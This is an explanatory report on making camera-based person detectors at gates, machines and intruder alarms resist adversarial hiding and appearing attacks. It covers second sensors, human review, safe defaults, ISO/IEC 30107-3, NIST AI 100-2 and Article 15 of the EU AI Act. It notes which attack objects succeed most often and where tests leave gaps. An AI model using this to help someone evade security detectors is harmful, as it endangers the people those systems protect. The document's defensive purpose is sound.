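When a check requires that no one be present, either the camera or the motion sensor should be able to raise the alarm. If a hiding attack defeats the camera on 8% of walks and the motion sensor independently misses 5% of people, both fail on only 0.4% of walks. However, their false alarms add up. If the camera causes two a week and the motion sensor three, a guard may have to deal with five.

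A check that requires someone to be present should pass only when both sensors detect a person. This works well for a machine that runs only while an operator is present, because a picture taped in front of the camera would not trigger a pressure-sensitive floor mat. It works less well at a gate, because an attacker holding up a printed face is a warm, moving person who would trigger a motion sensor. A depth camera that can tell a face from a flat sheet would be more useful there.

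The benefit of using two sensors depends on how hard it is to fool both at once. Man and colleagues cite a 2021 study of objects designed to be invisible to both camera and lidar. In their own simulation, an attacker who also controlled the other sensors escaped detection far more often, though they consider such an attack extremely difficult.

Cost can also lead companies to remove the second sensor. According to Na and colleagues, Amazon opened its first unstaffed shops in 2018 with many sensors, then replaced the depth cameras and weight sensors with ordinary cameras in 2023. A weight sensor can register that a product has left the shelf even if a patch hides the product from the camera.

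### Human review

People are good at recognising the pictures that fool detectors, so human review is a good safeguard against appearing attacks, as long as a guard sees the image before the gate opens. At a door with a few visitors an hour, this may cause little more than a short delay.

Guards' review does much less against hiding attacks, because guards usually see only the images that the detector reports. The system needs another trigger for showing them images, such as a motion sensor or a simple program that detects when many pixels change. The program would detect an intruder in patterned clothing, but also moving branches, headlights and cats.

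If 50 cameras each produced ten false alarms a day, as in the example above, and each alarm took 20 seconds to review, the guards would spend almost three hours a day reviewing them. Tired or bored reviewers make mistakes. Even a correct decision helps only if it reaches the people who act on it. At the Maryland school where police handcuffed a student over a crisp packet, security staff had already cancelled the alert.

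### Safe defaults

A system also needs a default for when it cannot reach a clear answer because the frames disagree, the sensors contradict each other, or the camera delivers no usable image. A presence-required check should then keep the gate shut or stop the machine. An absence-required check should raise an alarm or call a guard, and should never treat a black image from a covered lens as an empty yard.

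Designers can also require a second check for middling confidence scores, such as those from 0.3 to 0.7. An attack that lowers a person's score from 0.90 to 0.40 would then trigger the check. The patterned clothing that Huang and colleagues tested lowered the mean score to 0.39, so this rule would probably have flagged many of its wearers. It would miss an attack that lowers the score to 0.10, and it would also flag harmless objects such as a coat on a hook.

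Safe defaults make it easier for an attacker to provoke false alarms or keep a gate shut, so operators should record how often the default takes effect and investigate any sudden increase. A door that stays shut in doubtful cases also needs a manual release in case of fire.

### ISO/IEC 30107-3 and attacks on biometric sensors

The best-established official test for a related problem is ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard whose current edition dates from 2023. It covers biometric systems, which recognise people by features such as their face or fingerprint. A presentation attack is an attempt to deceive the sensor, for example with a mask, a photograph or a video on a phone. The standard describes how to test a system's ability to detect such attempts, and defines two main error rates:

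attack presentation classification error rate = attacks accepted as genuine / all attacks of the same kind

bona fide presentation classification error rate = genuine users classified as attacks / all genuine users

The error rates have to be read together, because a system that rejects everyone never accepts an attack. Testers calculate a separate attack acceptance rate for each kind of object used. If a system accepts none of 100 paper masks, 2 of 100 photographs and 40 of 100 phone screens, the average is 14%, but an attacker would choose the phone, so the relevant rate is 40%. Much of the research on detectors reports averages, which are less useful for this reason.

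The standard also has separate rates for presentations that get no response from the system. These rates matter when a pattern prevents a camera from finding a face, which helps an attacker mainly when the system is searching for banned visitors.

Testing to ISO/IEC 30107-3 would catch an appearing attack at a face-recognition gate if the testers tried that kind of printed face or pattern. The standard does not prescribe a complete list of attack objects or set a pass mark, so a good result is little evidence that the gate would resist a pattern nobody tried. The standard does not cover attacks on the link between the camera and the detector. It also excludes intruder alarms and simple presence checks because they do not recognise anyone, though a tester could apply the same method to them.

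### NIST AI 100-2

The main official reference on attacks against AI systems in general is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for NIST, the US standards agency. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, and by the stage at which they occur. Hiding and appearing attacks fall under its category of evasion attacks, which change the input to a trained model. Tampering with the training data is classed separately, as poisoning.

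The report identifies adversarial training, randomised smoothing (the classifier counterpart of median smoothing) and formal verification as the most promising mitigations against evasion. It warns that they can reduce accuracy or require a lot of computing, and that new defences need testing against strong adaptive attacks. The results for detectors support the need for such testing, since several filters failed once the attacker took them into account.

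NIST AI 100-2 is useful mainly for writing contracts and test plans. A buyer can use its terms to ask a vendor for the success rate of black-box evasion attacks with printed objects, which the vendor can either provide or refuse to provide. If the buyer asks only for "robustness", the vendor may supply results for rain and blurred images instead. The document contains no test procedure or error limit, so using it would not by itself reveal either attack.

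### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes further by making resistance to attack a legal duty for some systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* page explains that high-risk systems must maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that security measures should address. Providers must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

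What counts as appropriate depends on the system and its risks, and Article 15 sets no maximum error rate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and differences between their legal terms and those used in machine-learning research. For example, researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidental and deliberate changes, whereas Article 15 covers faults under robustness and adversarial examples under cybersecurity. A provider could therefore report good robustness without testing any attacks, though this would not fulfil the cybersecurity duty.

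#### Application dates

As of December 2026, the duties in Article 15 do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. The amended *Article 113* sets a general application date of 2 August 2026 but later dates for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists those dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

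The technical standards are late, which is one reason for the delay. A system that conforms to the EU's harmonised standards will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on quality management, and were still developing the others. Manufacturers therefore cannot yet consult a harmonised standard to find out which attacks a detector has to withstand.

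#### Which presence checks are high-risk

Many presence checks will probably never fall under Article 15. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists high-risk uses that include safety components of products and critical infrastructure, and remote biometric identification. A detector that stops a dangerous machine when its operator leaves could be a safety component. The July regulation also changed the EU's separate machinery rules, so the maker of such a machine has to check both those and the Act. A lift panel or an ordinary yard alarm that only reports "person" does not obviously belong to any of these categories. The Act's high-risk category for remote biometric identification also excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as many face-recognition gates.

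### Which documents would reveal an attack

| Document | Hiding attack on an intruder alarm | Appearing attack at a gate |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | No, outside its scope | Yes, if the gate uses face recognition and testers try that kind of object |
| NIST AI 100-2 | No, it classifies the attack but does not test for it | No, for the same reason |
| Article 15 | Only if the alarm is high-risk and the provider tests such attacks | Only if the gate is high-risk and the provider tests such attacks |

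The hiding column is weaker. An ordinary yard alarm can comply with all three documents even if nobody has tested whether it detects a person walking past in patterned clothing.

An operator can fill part of this gap by borrowing the method of ISO/IEC 30107-3. The operator would test each kind of object separately, for example a patterned shirt, a printed sheet and a life-size photograph, and report the worst result instead of the average. The test would cover the complete system, including the frame rule, the second sensor and the guard, and count each whole walk or attempt to open the gate as one trial. An equal number of ordinary visits would show how often the system raises false alarms or refuses ordinary visitors. If none of 60 attempts with one object succeeds, the true success rate for that object under the same conditions is below about 5%, with 95% confidence.
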